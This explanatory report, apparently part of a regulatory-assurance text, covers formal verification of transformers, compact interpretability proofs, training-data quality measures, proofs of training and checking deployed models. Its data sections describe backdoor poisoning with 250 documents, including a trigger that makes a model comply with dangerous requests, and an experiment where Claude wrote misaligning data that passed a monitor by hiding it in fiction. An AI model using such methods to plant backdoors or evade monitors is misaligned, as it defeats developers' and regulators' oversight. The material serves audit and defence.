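If each input can change by 0.3, the same steps put m between −0.2 and 2.1, and the proof fails. But the true minimum of m is 0.4, so the answer can't change. The computed minimum is too low because step 3 combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂. No input produces both, since the smallest h₁ requires a low x₁ and the largest h₂ requires a high one. A sound bound may be looser than necessary, so a failed proof does not show that a network is fragile.

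Linear bound propagation, the method behind a widely used program called CROWN, reduces this problem by keeping each limit as a formula in x₁ and x₂. If a neuron's input is always positive or always negative, ReLU is a straight line over the whole range and, as *BaB-prob* (2025) explains, needs no approximation. If the range includes zero, the program encloses ReLU between two straight lines. With changes of up to 0.3, h₂ is at most 0.917 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1), so

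m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.917 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) ≥ 0.35,

and the proof succeeds. A program could also find the exact minimum by treating "h₂ is zero" and "h₂ is positive" as separate cases, but the number of cases can double with every neuron. The exact problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every network, and there probably isn't one.

Bounds tend to get looser as a network gets deeper, because each layer starts from the previous layer's bounds and inherits any excess in them. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, explains part of the excess. A program that bounds one operation at a time adds up the worst cases of all the operations, even if no single input produces them together. For example, one step in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, measures how much 768 numbers vary. If the total change to these numbers is limited,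 any one of them could change by the full amount, but they cannot all do so at once. Bounding them separately overstates the second-order part of the effect (what remains after the best straight-line approximation) by a factor of 767. For the second-order parts of whole GPT-2 layers, Ataei's theory predicted bounds that were typically about 140 times too large. At the smaller changes tested, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times larger than predicted.

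### Why attention is harder than ordinary layers

Large language models are transformers, networks that alternate ordinary layers with a step called attention. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, which costs no accuracy if the program keeps its limits as formulas. In attention, the network turns each fragment of text into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. An attention head compares one fragment's query with the keys of the fragments it can see by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products, which gives a score s for each fragment. The softmax function then turns the K scores into shares that add up to 1,

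a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)),

and the head's output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

The head thus multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, which an ordinary layer never does. Let q be one number from a query and k one number from a key, both between −1 and 1. The formula q − k + 1 is an upper bound on the product qk, but it gives 1 instead of 0 at q = k = 0, and 3 instead of −1 at q = 1, k = −1. The formula k − q + 1 is also an upper bound. It is exact at q = 1, k = −1, but it too gives 1 at q = k = 0. Each score in GPT-2 small is the sum of 64 such products, so these errors can add up.

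An established verifier always uses the first of these two formulas. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) mix the two. Taking the lower of the two at every point would give the tightest limit, but the result would not be a straight-line formula, and the number of formulas would grow exponentially from layer to layer. But the lower of two numbers A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B), so Liu and colleagues could use existing straight-line limits for ReLU. The result is a mixture, (1 − α) × A + α × B, which is sound for any α between 0 and 1. Their program chooses α for each product with the same kind of optimiser that developers use to train networks.

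Liu and colleagues tested their verifier on networks that label reviews as positive or negative. These were TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers, and a set of networks with one to six layers that represent each word with 512 numbers. In each test, the numbers representing a single word could vary within some radius. With six layers, the largest radius they could verify was up to 3.6 times that of the earlier verifier. The two verifiers differed little with one layer, which fits the idea that small excesses build up with depth.

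Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solved the softmax step exactly. Given limits for each of the K scores, a program can find the lowest average the head could output by giving low values as much weight as possible. It sorts the fragments by value, gives the m lowest their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest, and computes the average for every m from 0 to K. The smallest of these K + 1 averages is always the true minimum. With 128 fragments, the program checks 129 candidates instead of 2^128 combinations of high and low scores. For example, if two fragments have the values 0 and 10, and both scores lie between 0 and 1, the lowest average is 10/(1 + e), or about 2.7.

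The tests used small image classifiers with attention. The easiest task was telling handwritten zeros from ones when the brightness of every pixel could change by up to 3% of its range. CROWN certified 20.3% of the images that the network classified correctly, and the new method certified 77.8%. With all ten digits and changes of up to 2%, CROWN certified 3.3% and the new method certified 12.9%.

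A full transformer block also has ordinary layers after the attention step. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, a one-block network with 32 numbers per image patch classified 70.8% of the pictures correctly. For changes of up to 2%, combining CROWN with the new method certified 14.0% of all pictures, up from 5.6% with CROWN alone. The network classified another 57% correctly, but these could not be certified, either because the network is fragile or because the bounds are too loose, and the failed proofs cannot be used to tell which. A narrower network, with 16 numbers per patch, was less accurate (67.2%) but had a higher certified rate (25.2%). A regulator that rewarded high certified rates could therefore push developers towards less accurate models.

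Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can get a tighter bound from the score limits alone. A tighter bound requires information that those limits leave out, such as which scores rise and fall together.

### Hard and easy cases for a single head

Ataei traces the main difficulty to the product of a query and a key that both vary, rather than to the softmax that follows. Even for one head and two fragments, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard if every number describing the fragments can vary within its own range. The proof encodes a known hard problem in the weights of an attention head, that of dividing the points of a graph into two groups with as many links as possible between them. If the score between the two fragments can change by a moderate amount, no fast method can even guarantee an approximate bound, within 0.5% of the output's range, for every such head unless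 P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

These results concern the most awkward heads that anyone could construct, and one of the easy cases matters for text. Suppose each word has a list of permitted synonyms. The output can exceed some number λ only if some choice of synonyms makes

e^(s_1)(v_1 − λ) + … + e^(s_K)(v_K − λ) > 0,

where v_j is the value of word j in the direction of interest. Once the word that supplies the query is fixed, each term depends on one other word, so the program can pick the best synonym for each word separately. It then adjusts λ until the largest possible sum is exactly zero, and repeats the calculation for each synonym of the query word. For the earlier question with 20 words and six choices for each, the program needs only about 700 scores to find the exact worst case among all 6^20 versions. This works only if the numbers that describe a word depend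 on that word alone, which is true in a model's first layer. After that, attention has mixed information from the other words into them.

For cases of intermediate difficulty, Ataei bounds a whole attention head in one calculation, so the bound accounts for how the scores and values change together. Ataei tested this on each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small separately, using five short prompts and allowing each input vector to change by a small percentage of its length. When the inputs could change by 0.1%, the certified limit typically exceeded the worst case found by search by about 1% of the output's possible movement. This gap grew to 13.5% for input changes of 1%, and to 21% for changes of 2%. The certified limit was tighter than CROWN's on every head in the comparison, usually by a factor of four to twenty.

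This accuracy takes much more computing time. With five fragments of text, a certificate took a median of 22 seconds when the query could vary, compared with a few hundredths of a second at most for CROWN. With 13 fragments it took more than six minutes, and a case handler's question with half a letter pasted in would contain hundreds of fragments. The certificate also limits only how far one head can push the result in a chosen direction, for example from "yes" towards "no". The other 143 heads and the ordinary layers respond to the same change, so the certificate does not show that the model's answer stays the same. Ataei leaves extending the method to several layers for future work.

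### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

The image and review certificates each cover only the inputs close to one particular input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on acc(M, D), the accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The task has only 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so they could run every one and compare each proven bound with the model's true accuracy.

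A proof consists of a general argument that a program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type, and a record of running that program on one network's weights. The simplest program tries all 16.8 million inputs. Another uses the structure of attention to show that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on a few related sequences, each containing at most three different numbers. This leaves at most a few hundred thousand cases to check.

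Even shorter proofs depend on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what procedure a trained network has learned. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, so they attend mostly to the largest number and copy it to the output. The proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations based on this explanation and assume that whatever the explanation leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible.

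| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Proved minimum accuracy (average over 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation, with careful accounting for errors | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder accounting | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify a minor part of the network, careful accounting | 2 million | 63.3% |
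| The same simplification, with the crudest accounting | 2 million | 0.0003% |

All six rows describe the same networks, which are almost always right. The last figure is a true but useless bound, which researchers call vacuous. Much as in the two-neuron example, careful accounting means that when two quantities depend on the same number, the proof should not assume one extreme value of that number for the first quantity and the opposite extreme for the second.

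Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of unexplained error as the main obstacle. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. Approximating the product as a whole leaves a small error. If a proof approximates each table separately and assumes the errors combine in the worst way, the limit on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound becomes trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice. They mention that a proof could consider typical errors instead of the worst ones, but then the result is no longer a guarantee.

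Random sampling is also a strong alternative to proof for measuring average accuracy. If a model made the expected eight or so mistakes on 10,000 random sequences, the 95% binomial confidence interval for its accuracy would lie above 99.8%. A proof is more useful for claims that sampling cannot establish, such as the absence of a hidden trigger.

Later work has extended compact proofs to other small networks and tried to automate the proofs. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as rearrangements of five objects. It turns competing explanations of the same networks into proofs, and a better explanation gives a shorter proof with a tighter bound. A regulator could use this method to compare two explanations of how a model works.

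People had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in all layers of a model with one shared set of features. The error limit passes from layer to layer as

ε_l ≤ K_l × ε_(l−1) + (new error in layer l),

where K_l is the most by which layer l can magnify a difference. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the limit after 12 layers is about 41. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the recipe gives a useful bound for a single ordinary layer but only a vacuous one for the whole model. The same work reports first signs that its measure of interaction between features could help detect models with hidden triggers, though this would be a warning sign and not a proof.

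Explanations of larger models often describe a stand-in instead of the model itself. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined stand-ins for single layers, which researchers train to extract features with human labels. In one example, slightly rewording a request about growing a pathogen culture changed its features to ones about workplace culture, which could mislead a safety auditor. Ladner and Althoff used verification to calculate an upper limit on how far a stand-in can deviate from its layer in GPT-2. The gap grew in later layers, and attacks confirmed that the growth was not just a result of loose bounds. Training a stand-in with verification in mind reduced the certified gap by about 90% in one layer. Even then, they could prove that a feature would survive the changes of wording for only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

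### What an authority would gain from a proof

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a compact proof as a verifier program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A regulator would check the general argument once and could then run the program on the weights of each new model of the same type. The regulator would not have to trust the firm's explanation, because a wrong explanation weakens the bound without making it false.

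Proofs would also avoid several problems that weaken test results. A proof the firm finds on its tenth attempt is as valid as one found on its first, and the authority would not need to keep any questions secret. Two correct checkers should also agree about a proof, whereas two laboratories running the same test may get different answers from the same chatbot.

Checking a certificate can also take much less computation than finding one. Ataei's certificates come from an optimisation program that may run for minutes and outputs, among other things, a list of multipliers. A fairly short formula converts any permitted list into a valid limit, and a poor choice of list would only make the limit looser. The authority could therefore evaluate the formula itself without checking how the firm found the multipliers. It would still have to trust its own checking program and the mathematics behind it,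 so both should be independently reviewed.

### Weights, meaning, rounding and scale

The first obstacle is that all these methods require access to the weights, which the model's developer may regard as its most valuable secret. The proof also holds only for those exact weights, so any further training would require a new proof.

The second difficulty is the specification, because small numerical changes suit pictures better than text. Liu and colleagues allow the numbers that represent a word to change within a radius, but that region may exclude a good synonym and include points that correspond to no word. Ladner and Althoff instead use a region that contains all of a word's listed synonyms, but a dictionary synonym may not fit the sentence. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next fragment changed in 21% of cases. If a regulator required that such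 replacements never change the prediction, GPT-2 would violate the requirement and no proof of compliance could exist, even though some of the changes may have been reasonable.

"The answer does not mislead the claimant" is much harder to write as a formula than "the output is the largest of four numbers". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unsolved whether formal guarantees are possible for behaviour in settings that are hard to describe formally. Most of these proofs also concern a single label or number, whereas a chatbot's answer consists of hundreds of fragments, each depending on the ones before it. Beaver, the program in the email-address study, bounds the probability that a whole model gives a bad answer, but only for one exact prompt at a time.

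A less obvious obstacle is that the mathematics assumes exact numbers, but computers round. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 10^16 + 1 − 10^16 gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run, Ataei found that the optimisation program reported a limit below a value known to be attainable, so those limits were invalid. The formula with the multipliers fixes this by including an allowance for rounding. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi computed their certified rates in ordinary rounded arithmetic. None of the certified clothing pictures at changes of 2% had a margin within 0.0001 of zero, so rounding probably changed no verdicts, but they acknowledge that this is not a full proof. The deployed model also rounds, often more coarsely, and a proof about the exact weights may not cover the rounded copy.

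Scale is the biggest obstacle. Ladner and Althoff report that verifiers do not yet scale even to all of GPT-2. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, and today's leading models probably have thousands of times as many. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies techniques that developers use to split large models across many processors. This should help with memory, but adding processors does not by itself tighten a loose bound. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still finds "a clear gap" between explaining a model's mechanisms and guaranteeing its safety.

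Proofs may become practical sooner for small components around a language model, such as a filter that sorts incoming requests, than for the model itself. The DistilBERT filter that Kumar and colleagues trained for erase-and-check has six layers, as many as the deepest networks that Liu and colleagues tested. However, the one- to six-layer networks in Liu and colleagues' tests leave out part of the usual normalisation step, so the match is imperfect. A firm that wanted a proof for its filter might have to design the filter with that proof in mind from the start.

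## What can be checked about the quality of training data

Nobody can yet prove that a full-size language model has no hidden trigger, so a regulator may want to examine the data it was trained on. For the benefits chatbot, that data consists of the firm's collection of, say, 3,000 questions with model answers, and the developer's corpus of hundreds of millions of web pages, books and other documents. A lawyer could check the firm's collection in a month or so. The developer's corpus is too large to read in full, so the regulator has to rely on programs, samples and the developer's records.

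### Measures of data quality

ISO/IEC 5259 is an international series of standards on data quality for machine learning. Its second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers 23 characteristics, including accuracy, completeness and representativeness. Most of its measures divide the number of items that meet a requirement by the number to which the requirement applies. The European standards bodies adopted this part without changes in May 2025.

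*Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standards often don't explain how to decide whether an item meets the requirement. For instance, the measure of syntactic accuracy counts the values that are "syntactically accurate" but gives no rule for recognising them. The paper sorts the measures by what a program would need to compute them. Some need only the data, others need a clean reference set or a limit chosen by an expert, and some need human judgement every time. Representativeness, which Article 10 of the AI Act requires of high-risk systems, is in the last group.

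*Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a report from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, gives formulas with worked examples. The first four rows of the table follow the report, and the last two follow common practice for text.

| Property | Measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | Labels that match an expert's ÷ labels checked | Whether experts agree |
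| Duplication | (Records − unique records) ÷ records | When two records count as the same |
| Coverage | Groups present ÷ groups that should be present | How much data each group needs |
| Provenance | Items with a documented origin ÷ items | Whether the documentation is true |
| Unlawful or harmful content | Items judged harmful ÷ items checked | Who judges, and by which law |
| Overlap with test sets | Test questions that share a long run of words with the corpus ÷ test questions | Paraphrases and translations |

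A label is the answer that the training data give as correct. If lawyers recheck 300 of the firm's 3,000 model answers and find nine wrong, label accuracy is 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 94–99%, so the full collection probably contains between 40 and 170 wrong answers. A simple automatic check may miss nearly all of them. Jung and colleagues replaced half the values in columns of a hospital table with other values from the same column. The score from their syntactic check barely changed, because every value was still a permitted one. When a language model judged each value in context, the score fell by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model answer that gives a deadline of five weeks instead of three contains this kind of error.

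The duplication figure depends on the definition of a duplicate. ETSI's example is a list of five contacts, three of them for the same person. Matching by email address gives a duplication rate of 40%. One of the three has a different telephone number, so matching by the number as well gives 20%. For long texts, programs usually compare runs of words. Let A and B be the sets of all five-word sequences in two letters. Their similarity is

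J(A, B) = (sequences in both) / (sequences in either).

If two letters each contain 100 distinct sequences and share 80 of them, they contain 120 distinct sequences in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 80/120, or 67%. A developer who removes texts above 80% similarity keeps both letters, while one who sets the limit at 60% removes one. A duplication rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the similarity limit.

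Coverage has a similar weakness, since a corpus with a single page in Maltese "covers" Maltese. Comparing proportions tells an authority more. If p_i is the share of group i in the data and q_i its share in real use, a common score is

1 − ½ × (|p_1 − q_1| + |p_2 − q_2| + …).

Suppose 90% of the questions in the firm's training data are about deadlines and 10% are about self-employment, while the split among case handlers' questions is 60% and 40%. The match score is 1 minus half the sum of the differences, or 1 − ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7. Someone still has to choose how to group the questions, and a data set can match real use by topic but not by language.

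For harmful content, developers run an automatic classifier over the whole corpus and can correct its count as they would a judge model's marks. If the classifier flags a share s of all documents, the true share is (s − f)/(t − f), where t and f are again the true and false positive rates. With s = 0.6%, t = 80% and f = 0.5%, the estimated true share is about 0.13%. If f is 0.55% instead, the estimate halves. Rarer content requires a more precise value of f, which people must label many documents to measure.

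prEN 18284, the standard meant to turn such measures into European requirements, was still a draft in July 2026, according to Luxembourg's standards portal (Portail Qualité, *AI ACT and Standardization*, 2026). It defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, for any kind of data and any AI technology, according to the German standards body's project page (DIN, *Artificial Intelligence*). *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), an outline by the working group's convenor, lists separate clauses on poisoned data and poisoned annotations, and one on the "semantic independence" of test data. Semantic independence would be a stricter requirement than the check in the last row of the table, which looks for long runs of shared words and so misses test questions that have been reworded.

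### Accepting a corpus on the strength of a sample

Factories have long used acceptance sampling to decide whether to take a delivery of parts without inspecting every one. The inspector draws n items at random and accepts the delivery if at most c of them are defective. If a share p of all items is defective, the probability of acceptance is

Pr(accept) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to c.

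An authority could treat a corpus in the same way, and China already applies a limit of this kind to training corpora. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random documents and accept the corpus if no more than four contain unlawful material. A corpus would pass about 3% of the time if 1% of its documents contained unlawful material, and about 95% of the time if 0.2% did. These rates are almost the same for a corpus of 100 million documents as for one of 100,000, which makes the method attractive for language models.

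The authority has to draw the sample itself from the final corpus, not from an earlier version or a folder of hand-picked examples. It should also sample each main source separately, because an average over the whole corpus can hide one very bad source.

The method works for faults that do harm in proportion to their share of the data. Now suppose that somebody has placed 250 harmful documents among 100 million. A random sample of 10,000 contains at least one of them with probability

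1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%.

The authority would need to sample about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of drawing a harmful one. If reviewers recognised only half of the harmful documents they read, it would need about 2.4 million.

### Why 250 documents matter

The number comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The study tested data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change what the model learns. The planted documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. Each document began with an excerpt from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random text fragments. A model that learned the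 pattern would write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size, while 100 were too few for any of them. Researchers had expected larger models to need far more poisoned documents, because they are trained on far more clean text. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

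In smaller experiments with two other backdoors, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues planted the other during the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it made the model comply with those requests when the trigger was present.

Today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion weights, and nobody has published the same experiment at their scale. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. But if the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant, a random sample becomes less useful for finding them as corpora grow. If 250 of ten billion documents were poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 would include at least one of them about once in 4,000 attempts.

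A developer can instead scan every document with a program. Jung and colleagues' check with a language model took about 30 milliseconds per table row. At that rate, 100 million rows would take five weeks, and longer documents would take more time or more machines. Suppose a filter catches 90% of 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of 100 million harmless ones. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 harmless ones. The developer could delete them all without reading them and lose a thousandth of the corpus. The 25 poisoned documents that remained would be well below the number that proved too few in the experiment. An attacker who expected such a filter could plant ten times as many documents to compensate.

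Scanning also depends on the filter recognising the poison. Random gibberish is easy to spot, but other harmful data may not be. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would act against the intentions of its developers and users. The data also had to pass an automatic monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

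The test was deliberately one-sided. Anthropic never deployed the models, and screening is only one of its defences. The experiment also did not measure how often such data occur by accident. For a certificate, passing a screen is evidence that the data are free of the faults the screen can detect, but only weak evidence that they are free of tampering by an opponent who can try the screen repeatedly. An authority with its own screen would have reason to keep it secret.

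### From data to behaviour

Even without an attacker, good data quality scores may not lead to good behaviour. Jung and colleagues compared these scores with the performance of a program that predicts which patients will fall. They introduced missing entries, wrong ages, typing errors and other faults into the test records but left the training data clean. As the error rate rose from zero to 50%, the probability that the program ranked a patient who fell above one who didn't dropped from 88% to 78%, and the relevant quality scores fell too. The experiment shows that a good program does worse on bad input, but it provides no evidence about models trained on bad data. It also used a table of patient records, not text.

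Some scores can also rise as the data gets worse. One ISO measure treats repeated values in a column as a fault. In the hospital table, the score on this measure rose as Jung and colleagues added typing errors, because each misspelling created a unique value. An authority that required a minimum score on this measure would have favored data with more errors.

For language models, the most relevant experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes data sets of 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including law and health, with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the wrong answers from any of the areas, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously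 wrong ones. Subtle errors are presumably harder to detect automatically, so a data set's measured quality may not predict its effect on the model. However, the data sets that caused misalignment contained only wrong answers, and the firm's collection with 3% errors might have no such effect.

Data without errors can cause the same problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have induced broad misalignment even with harmless or unrelated training data, and that the measured rate depends on the model and the training set-up as well as the data. A summary in Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that training on reasoning that looks acceptable can pass on misalignment if a misaligned model wrote it. No reviewer could find this fault by reading the texts, but a record of which model wrote them might reveal it. This is a reason to give provenance more weight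 than its simple ratio suggests.

Researchers are trying to better predict how training data will affect a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a language model rates a data set on four suspected causes of emergent misalignment, including whether the data teach a consistent bad character, and flags the rows that might contribute to it. A reliable forecast would let an authority reject a data set before anyone trained on it. Until one exists, data measures are more useful for finding faults than for certifying behaviour. An authority has good reason to reject a chatbot or demand more tests if 20% of the firm's model answers are wrong, but it still has to test the chatbot if only 1% are.

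### Which data did the developer really use?

All these measurements depend on the developer showing the authority the real training data. An outsider who doubts this can look for traces of particular texts in the finished model.

The most convincing test of this kind checks whether a model has memorised a test set. Suppose a benchmark was published as one file, with its questions in random order. An outsider computes how probable the model finds the whole file in the published order, and then in 99 other random orders. If the model has never seen the file, the published order has only a one-in-100 chance of ranking first, but if the model has memorised the file, that order will often rank first. Oren and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and used it to detect test sets of 1,000 questions in a model with 1.4 billion weights, even when the training data contained them only a few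 times. They also tested public models of up to 7 billion weights and found little evidence of contamination.

The test controls false positives well, but a developer can easily defeat it by shuffling the questions before training. It also needs the probabilities the model assigns to a text, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. A negative result does not prove that the model never saw the questions.

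Membership tests are meant to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. The usual method measures how well the model predicts the text, on the assumption that it better predicts texts it was trained on. This works poorly on large models because each document is a tiny part of the corpus, the model is typically trained on it only once or a few times, and many documents outside the corpus resemble ones in it. In 2024, Duan and colleagues tested several such methods on open models with up to 12 billion weights and a known corpus, and in most settings the methods were barely better than guessing. Some earlier studies that reported success had compared older documents from the corpus with newer ones from outside it, so the tests may have detected the date of a text instead of its presence in the corpus.

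Testing many documents together makes it easier to detect whether a model was trained on them. Suppose a test flags 10% of the documents that a model was trained on and 8% of those it was not. A flag on one document is then almost no evidence that the model was trained on it. But if the model was trained on a publisher's 10,000 published articles, the publisher could easily detect the difference by comparing them with 10,000 similar unpublished ones, since the difference would be about five times the expected random variation. Few publishers have that many comparable unpublished articles.

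An authority could prepare a better test in advance by generating 1,000 random sentences of the same form, publishing one on its website and keeping the others secret. A later model that was not trained on the published sentence would have only a one in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than all 999 others. But the test cannot show that the developer left the website out of the training data, because a model may be trained on a sentence once without memorising it.

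### Commitments and proofs of training

A cooperative developer can offer much stronger evidence by committing to the data before training, which prevents it from tidying up the corpus before an inspection. A program computes a fingerprint of each document, a short code that changes completely if a single letter changes. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single 32-byte code represents the whole corpus. The developer gives this code to the authority. Later, the authority picks random positions in the corpus, and the developer hands over the documents at those positions. For a corpus of 100 million documents, 27 further fingerprints are enough to prove that each document belongs to the committed collection.

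The authority can repeat parts of the training to check that the developer trained the model on that corpus and nothing else, which the commitment alone does not show. For this check, the developer also commits in advance to the order of the data and the random numbers used, and saves the weights at regular intervals. The authority picks some intervals, retrains from the weights saved at the start of each, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end. It has to allow for small differences because processors round differently.

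Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check in 2023 that requires less computation. A model predicts data particularly well just after training on them, so each saved copy should do better on the documents used shortly before it was saved. Their main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. The check can reveal that a developer skipped listed documents, but it does not search for training documents that the developer left off the list.

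Like sampling documents, repeating random parts of the training is likely to miss a small change. Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments lasted about 300 training steps, while the model's full training takes about 140,000. If a developer hid a similar change in three of 1,000 intervals, an authority that repeated ten of them at random would have only about a 3% chance of finding it. Repeating all of them would take as much computation as training the model again.

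Cryptography could in principle remove the need to sample. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs, which here are the data and the weights. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, a system that produces such proofs for training, and demonstrated it on an image classifier with 10 million weights. The authority could check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took up to 15 minutes per training step. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and the classifier is thousands of times smaller than a leading language model.

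| Method | What it can show | Model size in the experiments described |
|---|---|---|
| Order test | The model memorised a published test file | Up to 7 billion weights |
| Membership test | Weak evidence that one document was in the data | Up to 12 billion |
| Commitment to the corpus | Nobody changed the listed data afterwards | Any, since it does not involve the model |
| Checking saved copies for traces | The model read the listed data | Mainly 124 million |
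| Zero-knowledge proof of training | These data and this procedure produced these weights | 10 million |

Even a complete proof of training does not establish the quality of the data. If the committed corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, the proof will still be valid and will show that the developer trained on them.

### The public summary of training content

Most outsiders will see none of this evidence, but they can read the summary of training content that Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to publish for every general-purpose model, including open-source models. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025.

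In the template, providers must give the languages and types of content, the date of the latest data and the approximate size of the collection. For text, the middle size band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. Providers must name the large public data sets they used. They must also name their web crawlers, state when the crawlers collected data, and list the top 10% of internet domains by volume of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Other entries cover licensed data, data from users, text that other models generated, and the steps the provider took to respect copyright and remove illegal content.

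The benefits agency could check the summary to see whether the government's website is among the listed domains, and whether the model's data predate the latest change in sickness-benefit rules. A researcher could download a named public data set and measure its duplicates or its overlap with a benchmark, although the developer may have filtered the data set before training. A website's owner could compare the crawler and dates stated in the summary with the site's own access records. This is one of the few ways an outsider can catch a false statement in the summary.

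A reader can neither check whether the developer used a particular page nor calculate any of the six ratios for the whole corpus. The list of domains also omits the smallest sources, which can make up to 90% of all the domains. An attacker could plant 250 documents on just one of these omitted domains.

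## How to prove that a score belongs to the deployed model

Even a perfect record of how a developer trained a model describes only that model, and the benefits agency may be using a different one. When the firm reports that its chatbot answered 285 of 300 questions correctly, the authority can't tell from the score whether the firm used the stated questions and marking rule, whether the answers came from the stated model, or whether that model now answers the case handlers.

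*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money without telling its customers. It can send requests to a smaller model when demand is high, round the weights more coarsely, skip layers, drop the earlier parts of a long conversation, cut the reasoning short, or return a stored answer to a similar question. Changes can also happen without the provider's knowledge. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that a routing service between the user and the developer can swap the model, and that an attacker can tamper with the text in transit.

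### Hashes and commitments

A hash function can fingerprint a model's weights, just as it can fingerprint a training corpus. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same code. If the agency runs the model on its own server, an inspector can hash the weights there and compare the result with the code in the test report.

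A commitment is a published code that fixes a secret. The firm picks a long random number r, computes

c = H(r, W),

where W stands for the weights and H for the hash function, and publishes c. It can't later present other weights that fit c. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses. Nobody could guess the weights anyway, but an answer key to 20 yes-or-no questions has only about a million possible versions, and without r a computer could try them all in a second or so.

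The firm should commit to everything that affects the answers, including the standing instructions, the legal texts, the filters and the settings for picking each fragment. The authority can commit to its questions and marking program. The order of these steps can also rule out leaked questions. If the firm commits to the chatbot on 1 March and the authority draws its questions from queries case handlers typed after that date, nobody can have trained the chatbot on them.

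A commitment does not show which model a remote computer is running, so the firm could publish the code of a good model and answer questions with a cheap one. Song notes that a signed receipt with each answer would add little, because the firm under suspicion signs it. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, logs are the strongest evidence available in production today, but Amazon's Bedrock service logs requests only if the customer switches logging on.

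### Running the model again

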